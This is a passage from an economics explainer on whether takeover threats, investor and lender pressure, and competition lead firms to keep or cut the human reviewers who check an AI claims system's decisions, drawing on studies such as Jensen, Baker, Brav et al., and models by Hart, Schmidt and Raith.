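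Because states passed their laws in different years, the regression also compares firms that are just getting a law with firms that already have one. This biases the estimate if the effect of a law changes over time. Suppose two equal groups of firms start with costs of 100. One gets its law in year 2 and the other in year 3. A law raises costs by 1 in its first year and by 4 in its second, and nothing else changes.

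| Year | Firms with the early law | Firms with the late law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 101 | 100 |
| 3 | 104 | 101 |

Between years 1 and 2, costs rise by 1 in the early group and not at all in the late group, so the estimated effect is 1, which is correct. Between years 2 and 3, the late group gets its law and its costs rise by 1, but the early group's costs rise by 3, so the law appears to have reduced costs by 2. The regression gives the two comparisons equal weight, so its estimate is −0.5. The true average effect, over the three cases where a law is in force, is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2.

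Adding a third group of the same size that never gets a law raises the estimate to 1, which is still half the true average. The regression can also overstate the effect. If a law raised costs by 4 in its first year and by only 1 in its second, the regression on the original two groups would give an estimate of 5.5, while the true average would be 3.

### Baker's re-estimates

Baker first corrected the data by using old company filings to find where each company had been incorporated. The estimated effects of business combination laws generally became more significant, so errors in the data don't seem to explain the earlier findings.

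The results weakened when he looked at their timing. He compared covered and uncovered firms in each year from five years before a law to five years after, instead of estimating a single effect. Some of the differences had begun before the law passed, and others were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the standard regression, an existing trend can look like an effect of the law. If covered firms' costs had been rising by 1 a year faster than uncovered firms' all along, comparing the average for the two years before a law with the average for the two years after would show a relative rise of 2 that the law did not cause.

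Because states adopted the laws in different years, he then compared the firms newly covered each year only with suitable firms not yet covered, and combined the results. Most of the estimated effects of business combination laws were now close to zero. Overhead and debt still seemed to rise after poison pill laws, which confirmed that companies could use that defense, but those effects were no longer significant when he applied another modern method.

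The trends Baker found before the laws probably undermine the earlier studies more than the staggered dates do. If the laws had no effect in any year and the firms would otherwise have moved in parallel, every comparison in the regression would average zero, whatever the dates. Staggered dates can therefore only distort a real effect, while existing trends or chance can make one appear where none exists. Karpoff and Wittry counted 81 papers that used these takeover laws, and Baker cites a warning that using the same natural experiment so often makes false discoveries more likely.

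Baker's title is stronger than his estimates justify. After adjusting for firms' size and age, he estimated the effect of pill laws on overhead at zero, with a 95% interval from −2.8% to 2.7% of assets. For return on assets, the interval ran from −3.0 to 1.7 percentage points. Karpoff and Wittry's estimates for pill laws, a 1.2% rise in overhead and a 1.1-percentage-point fall in return on assets, are well within these ranges. Baker's results show that the evidence for an effect is weak, but they don't rule out one large enough to matter.

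### Whether the contrast between industries survives

Baker's main tests, like the Karpoff and Wittry estimates he reproduced, average over all industries. The average effect can be small even if the effect in concentrated industries is large, so these tests do not settle whether Giroud and Mueller's contrast between concentrated and competitive industries is real.

Comparing industries gave Giroud and Mueller some protection against error, because anything that affected all companies incorporated in a state equally would cancel out. They got similar results when they left out states that never passed a law, and when they measured concentration before the first law. They also found no sign of the difference between industries in the two years before a law passed.

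But companies in concentrated industries could use poison pills as easily as other companies. If pills made the laws redundant, the contrast must have another cause, such as a separate decline in concentrated industries that coincided with the laws. Giroud and Mueller also used staggered dates and the latest recorded state of incorporation. A proper retest would repeat Baker's year-by-year comparisons with the corrected data, separately for competitive and concentrated industries.

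Until someone does that, the contrast is a reasonable hypothesis, and an analyst should not use the 1.5-point figure to predict how much a protected firm will spend. But the criticism doesn't refute the quiet-life hypothesis either, because if the laws barely changed the threat of takeover, studying them could not show how managers behave when that threat disappears. For a particular dominant firm, it is more useful to find out whether anyone could remove its managers for spending too much on reviewers.

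## Checking the pressure from investors, buyers and lenders

A dominant firm can lose its slack even without a hostile bid. An activist fund can buy a small stake and campaign for cuts, a private-equity firm can buy the whole company with the board's consent, and lenders can claim the cash before managers spend it. Shareholders can also pay managers in shares, so that managers bear part of the cost of needless spending. Any of these pressures could lead the claims company to cut its reviewers' jobs, even if it had no rivals.

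### Free cash flow and debt

The financial economist Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that pressure from boards and from outsiders who might buy control matters most at firms with large rents, because rivals often do little to discipline them. These firms also tend to have the most free cash flow, the cash left after funding every project that earns more than investors require. Shareholders want that cash paid out, but managers would rather keep it because it gives them power and saves them from asking investors for money.

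Suppose the claims company settles 10 million claims a year at $12 each, and that $7 of its $8 basic cost per claim is cash while the other $1 is the return its investors require. Before paying reviewers, it has $50 million a year in cash left. Worthwhile projects take $15 million, which leaves free cash flow of $35 million. Suppose also that the reviewers cost $10 million a year and save the company nothing. Its managers can keep them and still have $25 million to spend on other things.

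Now the company borrows $300 million at 8% and hands the money to its shareholders. Interest is $24 million a year, which leaves $11 million. The managers can still pay the reviewers, but if the price of settling a claim falls by more than 10 cents, they will have to dismiss some reviewers or give up good projects. If the company had borrowed $350 million, it would already be $3 million short.

The managers could have promised to pay out the same amount in dividends, but they could cut a dividend later. Debt makes the promise believable because lenders can take a company that misses its payments to bankruptcy court. Jensen thought this threat also helps managers overcome resistance inside the firm to cuts.

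Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. Jensen argued that these companies should have been shrinking, but they kept exploring, even though estimated returns ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Exxon, for example, bought a maker of office equipment.

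Jensen also pointed out that share prices usually rose when companies announced that they would replace some of their shares with debt. These rises show that investors expected to gain, but not that the companies then cut waste. The tax deduction for interest explains part of the rise, though Jensen argued that it could not explain all of it.

The theory applies less to a fast-growing firm that spends all its cash on profitable projects. Such a firm has to keep raising money, and investors can examine its plans each time it does. They may care more about its growth than about its reviewers' wages, but if they do ask about those wages, managers who need new money every year can't ignore them.

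### Hostile bids

Hostile takeovers of American companies have become rare. Cain, McKeon and Solomon (2014), in *Do Takeover Laws Matter?*, counted completed takeovers from 1965 to 2013, leaving out banks, utilities, railroads and airlines. In 1967, 40% of takeovers were hostile, compared with about 5% in 2013. The fall was uneven, with new peaks in the 1970s and 1980s.

A firm's chance of being acquired in a hostile takeover was low even at its peaks. It reached 0.52% a year in 1973, and since 1995 it has stayed between about zero and 0.10%. At 0.10% a year, the chance over a decade is about 1 in 100.

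These figures understate the pressure, because a bid can change a firm without succeeding. Jensen describes how the oil companies Phillips and Unocal cut their spending and bought back shares under threat of takeover. Managers at other firms may cut costs to avoid attracting a bid, and a count of takeovers would not include those firms.

Stronger takeover defences may not explain the decline. Cain and colleagues found that successful hostile takeovers became more likely after courts and legislatures approved the poison pill, and they suggest that clear rules helped bidders see which obstacles they had to overcome. A raider can get round a pill by persuading shareholders to elect directors who will cancel it. A staggered board slows this down because only a minority of directors face election each year, so the raider usually has to win two annual votes to replace most of them. Karpoff and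 Wittry (2022), in *Corporate Takeover Defenses*, report that over 99% of mature American firms have at least one of six common defences, including staggered boards. Since nearly every firm has some defence, an analyst learns more from how quickly shareholders could replace the board than from the number of defences.

### Activist funds

An activist hedge fund can put pressure on managers without buying control of the company. It typically buys 5% to 9% of the shares, then presses the managers to sell divisions, pay out cash or change strategy. If they refuse, it can ask the other shareholders to elect its candidates to the board. Poison pills are little use against such small stakes.

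In *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (2011, revised 2015), Brav, Jiang and Kim matched 368 campaigns from 1994 to 2007 with census records of factories. Productivity at the targeted firms had been falling before the funds arrived. The factories that the firms kept were about 1% more productive than others in their industries in the year of the campaign, and nearly 4% more productive three years later. The firms sold 23% of their factories within three years, compared with 13% at other firms, and the sold factories improved under their new owners.

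Output per hour rose by 8% to 9% over three years, but hourly pay hardly changed. Pay for white-collar workers, the group that would include most reviewers, fell by 5%. The factories also spent more on information technology.

Funds choose their targets, so these firms might have recovered anyway. However, Brav and colleagues found that factories with a similar earlier decline but no activist did not recover. Firms whose managers openly fought the fund improved slightly more than the rest, which makes it unlikely that the managers had planned the changes themselves. Performance also improved in 199 cases where a fund kept the same stake but changed its official filing from passive investor to activist. This last result is not conclusive, because a fund may turn activist just when it sees that a firm is ready to improve.

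As with frontier scores, some of the measured gain could come from reduced oversight, because Brav and colleagues counted as output only the value of the goods factories shipped.

Dominant firms may face a different kind of campaign. In a 2013 draft, Brav and colleagues found that the productivity gain was 2.8 times as large in the least concentrated quarter of industries as in the most concentrated quarter, although funds targeted both about equally often. Firms in concentrated industries instead took on more debt, paid higher dividends, replaced more chief executives and eventually invested less. An activist at the claims company might therefore take the cash that pays the reviewers without ever mentioning them.

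### Pay tied to the share price

Suppose investors value each dollar of lasting yearly profit at $15. Dismissing the claims company's reviewers would then add $150 million to its market value. A chief executive with 0.5% of the shares would gain $750,000, which may not be enough to outweigh the unpleasantness of dismissing them. In the leveraged buyouts that Jensen described, where investors buy a company largely with borrowed money, top managers often received 15% to 20% of the shares. At 15%, the managers would together gain $22.5 million.

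Share-based pay doesn't always work against oversight. If investors expect missed errors to lead to lawsuits, the share price will fall when the firm cuts its reviewers, so managers will have a reason to keep them. Share-based pay is most likely to lead managers to cut reviewers when investors can't see how many errors the reviewers catch and managers can sell their shares before the losses from missed errors appear.

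### Buyouts

A private-equity firm buys companies with its investors' money and a lot of debt, usually planning to sell them within several years. Such a buyout can combine all the pressures described so far, since the company gets a single controlling owner, heavy interest payments and managers with large shareholdings. Jensen noted that debts ten times the owners' stake were not uncommon in the 1980s.

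In *The (Heterogeneous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts*, Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues compared thousands of American buyouts between 1980 and 2013 with millions of other firms. Employment at previously listed companies fell by an average of 12% in the two years after a buyout. Brav and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same economists as evidence that buyouts raise productivity. But Davis and colleagues found that the effects on jobs and productivity varied widely with credit conditions, the private-equity group and the type of buyout, so the 12% average is a poor forecast for any one firm. It also doesn't show which employees left.

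### Nursing homes

The closest measured case of owners cutting human care and supervision comes from American nursing homes. Private-equity firms owned less than 1% of skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9% in 2015, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021). The government provides about three quarters of a typical home's revenue, and patients often can't judge the care they will get. Insurers who can't see how the claims company reaches its decisions have a similar problem.

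*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021, revised 2023) covers about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private-equity firms bought 1,674. The data include 4.2 million short-stay patients insured by Medicare, the federal programme that mainly serves older people.

After a buyout, nursing assistants worked 3% fewer hours per patient each day. Assistants do most of the daily care, such as helping patients move and keeping them clean. But the homes employed more registered nurses, whose work is the most medical, and seem to have maintained the quality of care for the sickest patients.

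In a simple before-and-after comparison with other homes, deaths during the stay or in the next 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. But the homes had also begun to take healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used how far each patient lived from nearby facilities. Patients tend to choose a nearby facility, and those who lived near a private-equity home were no sicker by any available measure. With this correction, going to such a home raised deaths by 11%. If 0.3 percentage points is about 2%, the normal death rate is roughly 15%, so an 11% rise means between one and two extra deaths per 100 patients. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, put the rise at 10% and the total at 20,150 lives lost over twelve years.

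The difference between 2% and 11% depends on the distance method, which would give misleading results if patients living near private-equity homes were sicker in ways that weren't recorded. Other measures of harm also changed with the method. Pressure ulcers rose by 8.5% in the simple comparison but didn't rise in the corrected one. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that private-equity firms did not choose homes at random, and that their method only partly allows for this. The study also can't show how many of the deaths resulted from the cut in assistants' hours.

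Some research reached different conclusions. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five chains in Ohio that used a similar distance method and found little sign of worse quality, though it didn't examine deaths. Two other studies found that homes owned by private equity did as well as other homes or better during the COVID-19 pandemic.

They also cite work by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that private-equity owners increased nurse staffing in competitive markets and reduced it in concentrated ones. This may be because nursing homes with rivals have to attract patients with better care, as English hospitals do, though patients respond weakly to published quality ratings. If the finding is right, market power let owners who wanted more profit cut staff with less risk of losing patients, so it didn't protect human care from them.

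The homes' reported net income didn't rise after buyouts, but their interest payments more than tripled. Fees to the new owners and rent on buildings the homes had sold also went up. The savings therefore didn't show up in net income, and an analyst who checks only a firm's profit could miss how much its owners are taking out.

### What blocks the pressure

Some firms have arrangements that keep outside shareholders from forcing cuts. One is dual-class shares, where one class carries more votes than the other. If a founder owns 15% of the shares with ten votes each and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder controls 64% of the votes. An activist with 8% of the shares would have 3.4% of the votes. Karpoff and Wittry note that American managers were already using dual-class shares against challengers by the early twentieth century. A founder who owns more than half of a company with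 one vote per share is just as secure.

A foundation that holds most of the votes can go further, because it has no shareholders of its own and may have a duty to keep the company independent. But a foundation that relies on dividends to fund its grants may want cost cuts as much as any other owner.

A public-benefit charter requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. It helps directors defend their spending on reviewers if they are sued, but shareholders still elect the directors, so the charter gives weak protection unless someone who supports that spending controls the votes.

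None of these arrangements protects a firm from its lenders. They also protect whoever controls the firm, not the reviewers. A founder with 64% of the votes can keep the reviewers even if every other shareholder objects, but can also dismiss them all at any time.

### Reading one firm's exposure

| What to check | What leaves reviewers exposed | Signs that change is near |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the votes | No holder has close to half, or the controlling holder wants higher profits | A founder sells shares or retires; extra votes are about to expire |
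| How fast shareholders can replace the board | All directors face election every year | An investor nominates rival directors |
| Cash and performance | Large idle cash, or returns below those of similar firms | A large investor changes its filing from passive to activist |
| Appeal to a buyout firm | Steady cash, little debt and owners willing to sell | The board announces a review of "strategic alternatives" |
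| Debt | Little cash left after interest and repayments | A large loan falls due, or profit nears the minimum that lenders require |
| Managers' pay | Large shareholdings, or bonuses for higher margins | A new bonus plan, or a chief executive known for cutting costs |

Votes and debt are a sensible starting point because they determine how much the other rows matter. For debt, the analyst can divide the cash left after interest, repayments and worthwhile projects by the yearly cost of oversight. The claims company's ratio is 3.5 without debt and 11/10, or 1.1, with $300 million of debt and no repayments due.

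The evidence on how often firms face these pressures is old. The activist campaigns studied date from before 2008, and the data on hostile bids and buyouts end in 2013. To estimate current odds, an analyst should count recent campaigns and buyouts among similar firms.

Suppose the founder with 64% of the votes runs the debt-free claims company and values its reviewers. An activist's letter then matters little, and the analyst should watch the founder's health, share sales and succession plans. If the company borrowed $300 million due in 18 months, the lenders' refinancing terms could matter more than the founder's wishes. Refinancing at 9% instead of 8% would add $3 million a year in interest and leave the company $2 million short of the reviewers' wages.

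## Finding out what managers spend the surplus on

A firm with a large surplus and secure managers can pay for human oversight, but its managers may prefer to spend the money on something else. In the 1950s and 1960s, economists developed managerial theories of the firm, which describe what managers pursue when owners and rivals leave them some choice. Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, reviewed these theories and argued that managers have this freedom mainly because they have no urgent worries about earnings, and less because owners cannot control them. He thought managers have this freedom when new firms are unlikely to enter the market and no existing rival is expanding so fast that it must take their customers.

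### Sales and growth

William Baumol proposed in 1959 that managers try to maximise revenue, as long as profit stays high enough to satisfy shareholders. This can leave no money for oversight even in a very profitable firm. Suppose the monopolist from the Cournot example, which makes a profit of (100 − q)q − 150 if it sells q units without oversight, has a marginal cost of 50. Its highest possible profit is 2,350, from selling 50 units. If shareholders are content with 2,000, a manager who wants to maximise revenue will lower the price until the firm sells 68.7 units. With oversight at 5 per unit, the firm could sell only 57.8 units before profit fell below 2,000, and revenue would be 4.6% lower. The firm could pay for oversight and still earn 2,106, but the manager uses the surplus to lower prices instead.

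Robin Marris argued in 1964 that managers want their firm to grow because their pay, power and reputation grow with it. They finance much of the growth by keeping profits in the firm, but if they keep too much profit or invest it badly, the share price falls and a takeover becomes more likely. Suppose a firm earns 20% a year on its assets, keeps 60% of that and so grows by 12%. If oversight lowers the return to 18%, growth falls to 10.8%. To keep growing at 12%, the managers would have to keep two thirds of the profit, leaving shareholders with 6% of assets a year instead of 8%. Managers who want growth would therefore resist paying for oversight unless it prevented mistakes that drive customers away.

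### Staff that managers like to have

Oliver Williamson's theory, published in 1964, is more promising for reviewers. He thought managers value some kinds of spending for their own sake, which Williamson (1972) calls expense preference. They like having staff, because a larger department brings status and promotions. They also like perquisites, such as generous expense accounts, and discretionary profit, which is what remains after tax, perquisites and the minimum that shareholders require. Koutsoyiannis (1975), in *O. Williamson's Model of Managerial Discretion*, explains that managers' jobs are in danger if profit falls below that minimum.

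Williamson's main result is that such managers hire staff past the point where the staff pay for themselves. Write S for spending on staff and B(S) for what the staff bring in, including losses they prevent. One more dollar of staff brings in B′(S), so if the tax rate on profit is t, it changes profit after tax by (1 − t)(B′(S) − 1). Let Us be the satisfaction the manager gets from another dollar of staff and Ud the satisfaction from another dollar of discretionary profit. He stops hiring when the two effects cancel out:

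Us + Ud(1 − t)(B′(S) − 1) = 0,

which gives

B′(S) = 1 − (Us/Ud)/(1 − t).

A manager who cares only about profit has Us = 0 and spends on staff until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar. If he also likes having staff, Us is positive and he spends past that point, so the last dollar brings in less than one.

Suppose that the last dollar the claims company spends on reviewers saves it 1.5 − 0.05S dollars, where S is its total spending on reviewers in millions of dollars. Profit is highest when it spends $10 million. If there is no tax and its manager values a dollar spent on reviewers as much as 20 cents of profit, he will spend $14 million. The extra $4 million lowers profit by only $400,000, because most of the additional reviewers save nearly as much as they cost. With a 20% tax on profit, he would spend $15 million, since the government would bear part of the cost. Machlup also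 pointed out that a higher profit tax encourages avoidable expenses.

The same formula covers a manager who dislikes having reviewers. If he would give up 20 cents of profit to avoid a dollar of reviewing, Us is negative, and without tax he will spend only $6 million, so the company will miss errors worth catching. Stronger competition would push both kinds of manager towards $10 million, because each dollar of profit matters more to them when their jobs are at risk. It could therefore add reviewers at companies whose managers dislike having them, although it would cut reviewers where managers like having them.

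The kind of manager a firm has may depend on where the reviewers work. A head of compliance who hires reviewers gets a larger department, but a head of operations gets slower decisions and more arguments, and may prefer to hire engineers. Williamson's theory predicts that managers will overspend on staff, but not which staff. Machlup suspected that managers spent much of the excess profit from weak competition on causes they believed worthy, and he saw no way to predict how much each cause would get.

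### Payments that hold the firm together

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described the firm as a coalition with no single aim, whose members, such as managers, workers and investors, bargain over what it does. Each member must receive enough to stay. Suzuki, writing on slack and innovation, quotes their definition of organizational slack as the gap between the firm's resources and "the payments required to maintain the coalition". Slack can be high wages or dividends, low prices, or a department that someone important wants. It grows in good years and cushions the firm in bad ones, because the firm can cut it without losing anyone it needs.

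Suppose the claims company spends $10 million on reviewers partly because its chief lawyer wants them, and she would resign if the budget fell below $6 million. The other $4 million is slack, which managers can cut in a bad year without losing her. If nobody would leave over the reviewers, managers could cut the entire budget. Claimants would object most if they knew what the reviewers did for them, but they usually have no contract with the company and no business to take elsewhere.

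Machlup also offered a rough guide to which expenses a firm might cut when profits fall after years of ease. He separated expenses needed for present or future production from those that are not. The second group included public-spirited spending, managers' personal pleasures and waste. Reviewers who mainly protect claimants would also fall into that group, so a firm in trouble might cut them too.

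### Who received the rents in banking

Economists tested for expense preference in banks before they had good measures of efficiency. Franklin Edwards reported in 1977 that American banks in more concentrated markets spent more on wages and salaries, and took this as evidence that their managers liked having staff. In 1980, Hannan and Mavinga found that, in such markets, banks controlled by managers spent more on items managers might enjoy than banks controlled by owners did. That suggests ownership matters more than Machlup allowed. However, a larger wage bill can also mean better service or a stronger union, so these tests can't show what the managers wanted. The higher wages that followed state antitakeover laws are ambiguous for the same reason.

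A preference for male employees is easier to distinguish from good service. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that some employers forgo profit to hire workers they prefer. If men and women are equally skilled but men cost more, an employer who insists on men has higher costs than a rival who doesn't. Strong competition should eventually drive that employer out of business, but an employer who faces little competition can continue indefinitely.

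Orley Ashenfelter and Timothy Hannan tested this in 1986 with banks in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Black (1999), in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination*, reports that they found that women made up a smaller share of bank employees in more concentrated markets. Such a comparison can't rule out that other differences between towns, such as the supply of qualified women, explain the result.

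Black and Strahan (2001), in *The Division of Spoils*, used bank deregulation as a better test. In the 1970s, only 12 states let banks open branches freely statewide. For each state that later relaxed its limits, Black and Strahan compared the change in bank employees' wages with the change in other workers' wages, then subtracted the same difference in states that had not deregulated. This removes national trends in bank pay, which rose from an average of about $30,000 in 1976 to $40,000 in 1996, after inflation.

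Relative to those trends, men's wages in banking fell by about 12% after deregulation and women's by 3%, so women's pay rose by about 10% relative to men's. The share of managerial posts that women held rose by about 4 percentage points, or roughly a tenth of its average. Changes in workers' measured skills did not explain the lower wages. Lower demand for workers did not seem to explain them either, because banking's share of employment did not fall significantly.

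The wage figures alone don't prove that managers favoured men, who may have held more of the jobs that carried extra pay or bargained harder for it. The change in managerial posts supports Becker's explanation more directly, because banks under pressure to save money had a reason to promote women whom they had kept in lower jobs. Black also describes her study with Elizabeth Brainerd of American manufacturing from 1977 to 1994, in which rising imports narrowed the pay gap between otherwise similar men and women more in concentrated industries than in competitive ones. The average rise in imports in concentrated industries accounted for about a quarter of the narrowing across manufacturing, although trade as a whole lowered women's relative pay.

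It is less certain that competition from other banks caused the changes in banking. Black and Strahan assumed that deregulation reduced rents, but the estimates of Tsionas and colleagues give reason to doubt that assumption. Some of the pressure may also have come from new owners after mergers.

These findings are still the closest measured parallel to discretionary oversight. The banks' managers seem to have spent money on a practice that lowered profit and that customers rarely noticed, and they spent less on it once they came under pressure. But the practice benefited many people inside the banks, including senior men who could defend it. Fewer powerful colleagues usually benefit from the work of reviewers who protect claimants, so firms under similar pressure might cut those reviewers more quickly.

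### When customers pay for a costly practice

Competition can also increase spending that looks like a luxury. Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, studied 34 large cuts in American import tariffs from 1992 onwards, which lowered the tariff from 2.6% to 1.3% on average. She matched 254 firms in the affected industries with 254 similar firms in related industries without such cuts. She then compared changes in their scores on an index that counts social strengths in areas such as employee relations, product quality and the environment.

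The average firm had 1.75 strengths before the cut. Over the next three years, firms facing more foreign competition gained 0.3 to 0.4 more strengths than the others, or 18% to 23% of that average. The two groups' scores had followed nearly the same path for five years before the cut and did not clearly separate until two years after it. Adjusting for changes in advertising made little difference.

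Flammer argues that American firms could not match foreign rivals on cost, so they tried to win over local customers and employees. The effect was stronger in industries that sell to consumers, and firms focused more on customers and employees than on the environment or society at large. If this explanation is right, most of the new spending was meant to increase profit, so it wasn't discretionary. The index also covers only practices that outside raters can see, so a firm could have raised its score by adding a visible programme while dropping a check that no rater knew about.

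*Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* supports Flammer's explanation. In data from 48 countries between 2002 and 2015, stronger competition increased firms' social spending, particularly in countries whose social norms favoured it. But *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?* found that Chinese firms facing more competition had worse environmental records, and concluded that most could not escape competition by being greener. A firm has little reason to pay for a practice that its customers don't value or can't check.

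Suppose the claims company's reviewers cost $1 a claim and prevent errors that would cost an insurer $1.50 a claim in complaints and fines. If the insurer can see that the reviewers work, it will pay up to $1.50 more for the service, so a company with reviewers can win business from a rival without them. If the insurer needs an independent audit to be sure, the audit must cost less than the remaining 50 cents a claim. If the errors would cost the insurer only 50 cents a claim because claimants bear the rest, it won't pay for the reviewers even if it knows they work.

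Visibility can also distort how reviewers work. An insurer can easily check how many reviewers a company employs, but not how carefully they read. A company competing for that insurer's business has a reason to keep its reviewers but rush them.

### Whether the managers want oversight

To judge whether a dominant firm's surplus protects its reviewers, an analyst should first find out who inside the firm wants to keep them and what that person controls. A chief executive who has defended the reviewers' budget before is better evidence than a statement of the firm's values. It also helps to know who would gain from cutting them. If the head of operations controls the reviewers' budget and receives a bonus for fast decisions, that person has a financial reason to cut them.

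Past budgets show how much managers want oversight when they have money to spare. Suppose the claims company's surplus before paying reviewers rose from $20 million to $40 million, while spending on reviewers rose from $8 million to $9 million. Reviewers now receive 22.5% of the surplus, but they received only 5% of the increase. Machlup warned that managers may divide money differently as they have more of it, so the 5% is a better guide to how they would spend another increase. A year of falling profits would show more about which spending they would protect. The analyst should allow for changes in the number of claims and in the error rate, since either could change how many reviewers the company needs.

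She also has to ask whether oversight makes the managers' lives easier or harder. It can make them easier by preventing scandals, or by giving a manager someone else to blame for a bad decision. A manager may therefore want reviewers without wanting them to find anything. Oversight can make managers' lives harder because a reviewer who rejects the AI system's decisions causes friction. Machlup's list of obstacles to maximum profit and Leibenstein's theory both include people's wish to avoid friction at work.

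Suppose the company's reviewers catch 50,000 serious errors a year, or one in every 200 claims, and each correction takes managers and engineers half an hour to sort out. That adds up to 25,000 hours, about the working time of 15 people. The cost is small for a company that spends $10 million on reviewers, but the managers themselves have to deal with the arguments over corrections. A manager who wants a quiet life may prefer to approve whatever the system proposes, and can encourage reviewers to do the same by questioning every rejection but never an approval.

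Stigler would have said such a manager is buying leisure with the firm's money, and the payroll would not show it. The analyst could ask the company to slip claims with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they catch. She could also check whether reviewers who often overrule the system and turn out to be right are promoted as often as their colleagues. If they aren't, the company may be teaching its reviewers not to object.

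## Predicting whether more competition will reduce slack

Competition reduces managerial slack in some economic models and increases it in others, so an analyst has to work out which model resembles the firm in question. Economists long assumed that a manager who wants a quiet life would have to work harder when rivals arrive, but they found this hard to derive from a model in which owners and managers each pursue their own interests.

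### Why the obvious answer is hard to derive

Michael Jensen and William Meckling objected in 1976 that the owners of a monopoly have as much reason to curb slack as any other owners, according to Holmstrom and Tirole's *The Theory of the Firm* (1987). If the claims company wastes $1 million, its owners lose $1 million, whether or not it has rivals. The manager enjoys the slack, but the owners pay for it, and they can offer him a bonus to give it up.

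Selection can force a firm to close if its costs are too high, as in the Cournot example, but a dominant firm could often survive several new rivals. Competition will reduce slack at such a firm only if it changes the bargain between owners and managers.

### When every firm's costs fall together

Hart (1983), in *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme*, described an industry in which some firms are run by managers and others by owners who maximise profit. All the firms have the same marginal cost, and competition is stronger when more of them are owner-run. A manager's pay depends only on his own firm's profit. He needs a minimum income and gets no benefit from anything above it, so he works just hard enough to reach the profit that earns him that minimum. If costs fall, he works less and profit stays the same.

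Suppose cheaper computing saves the claims company $2 a claim. If its rivals' costs don't fall, they have no reason to expand, so the price stays at $12 and the manager can let other costs rise by $2 a claim and still reach his profit target. But if owner-run rivals get the same saving, they will expand and the price will fall, say by $1.50. The manager then has room for only 50 cents of extra slack per claim, assuming the company handles as many claims as before.

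Hart also assumed that owners cannot tie their manager's pay to the market price, an assumption Holmstrom and Tirole found hard to justify. Owners who saw the price fall by $1.50 could infer that costs had fallen across the industry and demand more from the manager.

The result depends even more on what managers want. Scharfstein (1988), in *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, gave them more ordinary preferences, so that they respond more to money, and found that competition can increase slack. An example simpler than his model shows why preferences matter. Suppose a manager receives 1% of profit and could save 50 cents a claim by reorganising the office. With 10 million claims, this would add $50,000 to his pay. If rivals take 4 million of the claims, it would add only $30,000. A manager who wants at least $40,000 for the trouble will reorganise the monopoly but not the competitive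 firm. A manager like Hart's, who must reach a profit target, may do the opposite, because he has no need to reorganise until competition reduces profit.

Hermalin (1992), in *The Effects of Competition on Executive Behavior*, divided the influence of competition into four effects and found that each could increase or reduce slack. He also found conditions under which competition does reduce slack. Some of these require that competition lower the executive's expected income and that ease be a normal good, meaning one that people buy more of as they get richer. An executive who expects to earn less then gives up some ease. Hermalin also showed that giving shareholders more bargaining power can make slack respond more to competition. New rivals may therefore affect slack less at a firm whose shareholders have little bargaining power.

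### Fear of closure and smaller profits

Klaus Schmidt (1997), in *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition*, added the risk of closure. Competition increases this risk, so managers work harder to avoid it. But competition also reduces profit, which can make owners less willing to pay for effort. Schmidt identified circumstances in which competition always reduces slack, but in general effort may rise when a monopoly faces its first rivals and then fall when competition becomes too intense.

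A simplified case shows how this can happen. A manager chooses effort e, which is also the chance that he succeeds in cutting the firm's cost. The effort costs him e²/2, so each further increase is harder than the last. Success is worth D to the owner, who pays him a bonus of b for it. Failure brings the manager an expected loss of K, which is the chance that the firm then closes multiplied by what he would lose. He therefore maximises

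eb − (1 − e)K − e²/2,

which gives e = b + K. The owner knows this and chooses the bonus to maximise

e(D − b) = (b + K)(D − b).

The best bonus is b = (D − K)/2, and effort is then e = (D + K)/2. These formulas apply if K is no larger than D and effort does not exceed 1.

| Market | Value of success to the owner (D) | Manager's expected loss from failure (K) | Bonus | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
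| Monopoly | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A few rivals | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Many rivals | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.025 | 0.375 |

Effort rises only if K rises by more than D falls. The first few rivals reduce D by 0.1 but raise K by 0.3, so the manager works harder. Further rivals reduce D by another 0.3 but raise K by only 0.05, so he then works less than the monopolist's manager did.

The example assumes that the manager's salary is high enough to keep him despite the risk of closure. If the owner had to raise the salary to compensate him for that risk and for his effort, effort would be D + K, which is twice as high in every row but still rises and then falls.

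D often falls as competition increases because each firm sells less and so saves less by cutting its cost per unit, as in the Cournot example. But a firm with lower costs can also take customers from its rivals, and this is easier in a more competitive market. *How Does Product Market Competition Shape Incentive Contracts?* (Cuñat and Guadalupe, 2005) reviews a more general model by Xavier Vives in which either effect can be larger, although the chance to take customers usually matters more. So an analyst shouldn't assume that D will fall, and should ask how many buyers a firm would gain by charging slightly less.

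### When firms can enter and leave

In the simplified case, the number of rivals is fixed. Raith (2003), in *Competition, Risk, and Managerial Incentives*, let firms enter when they can make a profit and leave when they cannot. In this model, owners give managers stronger incentives to cut costs when products become closer substitutes or the market grows, and weaker incentives when entry becomes cheaper.

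To see why, suppose that insurers send out 100 million claims a year, and that ten equal firms settle them. Each firm earns $1 a claim above its running costs and has fixed costs of $10 million, which include a normal return to investors, so it just breaks even. Then the margin falls to 50 cents for one of two reasons.

| Situation | Fixed cost per firm | Claims per firm needed to break even | Number of firms | Yearly value of saving 10 cents a claim |
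|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, with a margin of $1 | $10 million | 10 million | 10 | $1 million |
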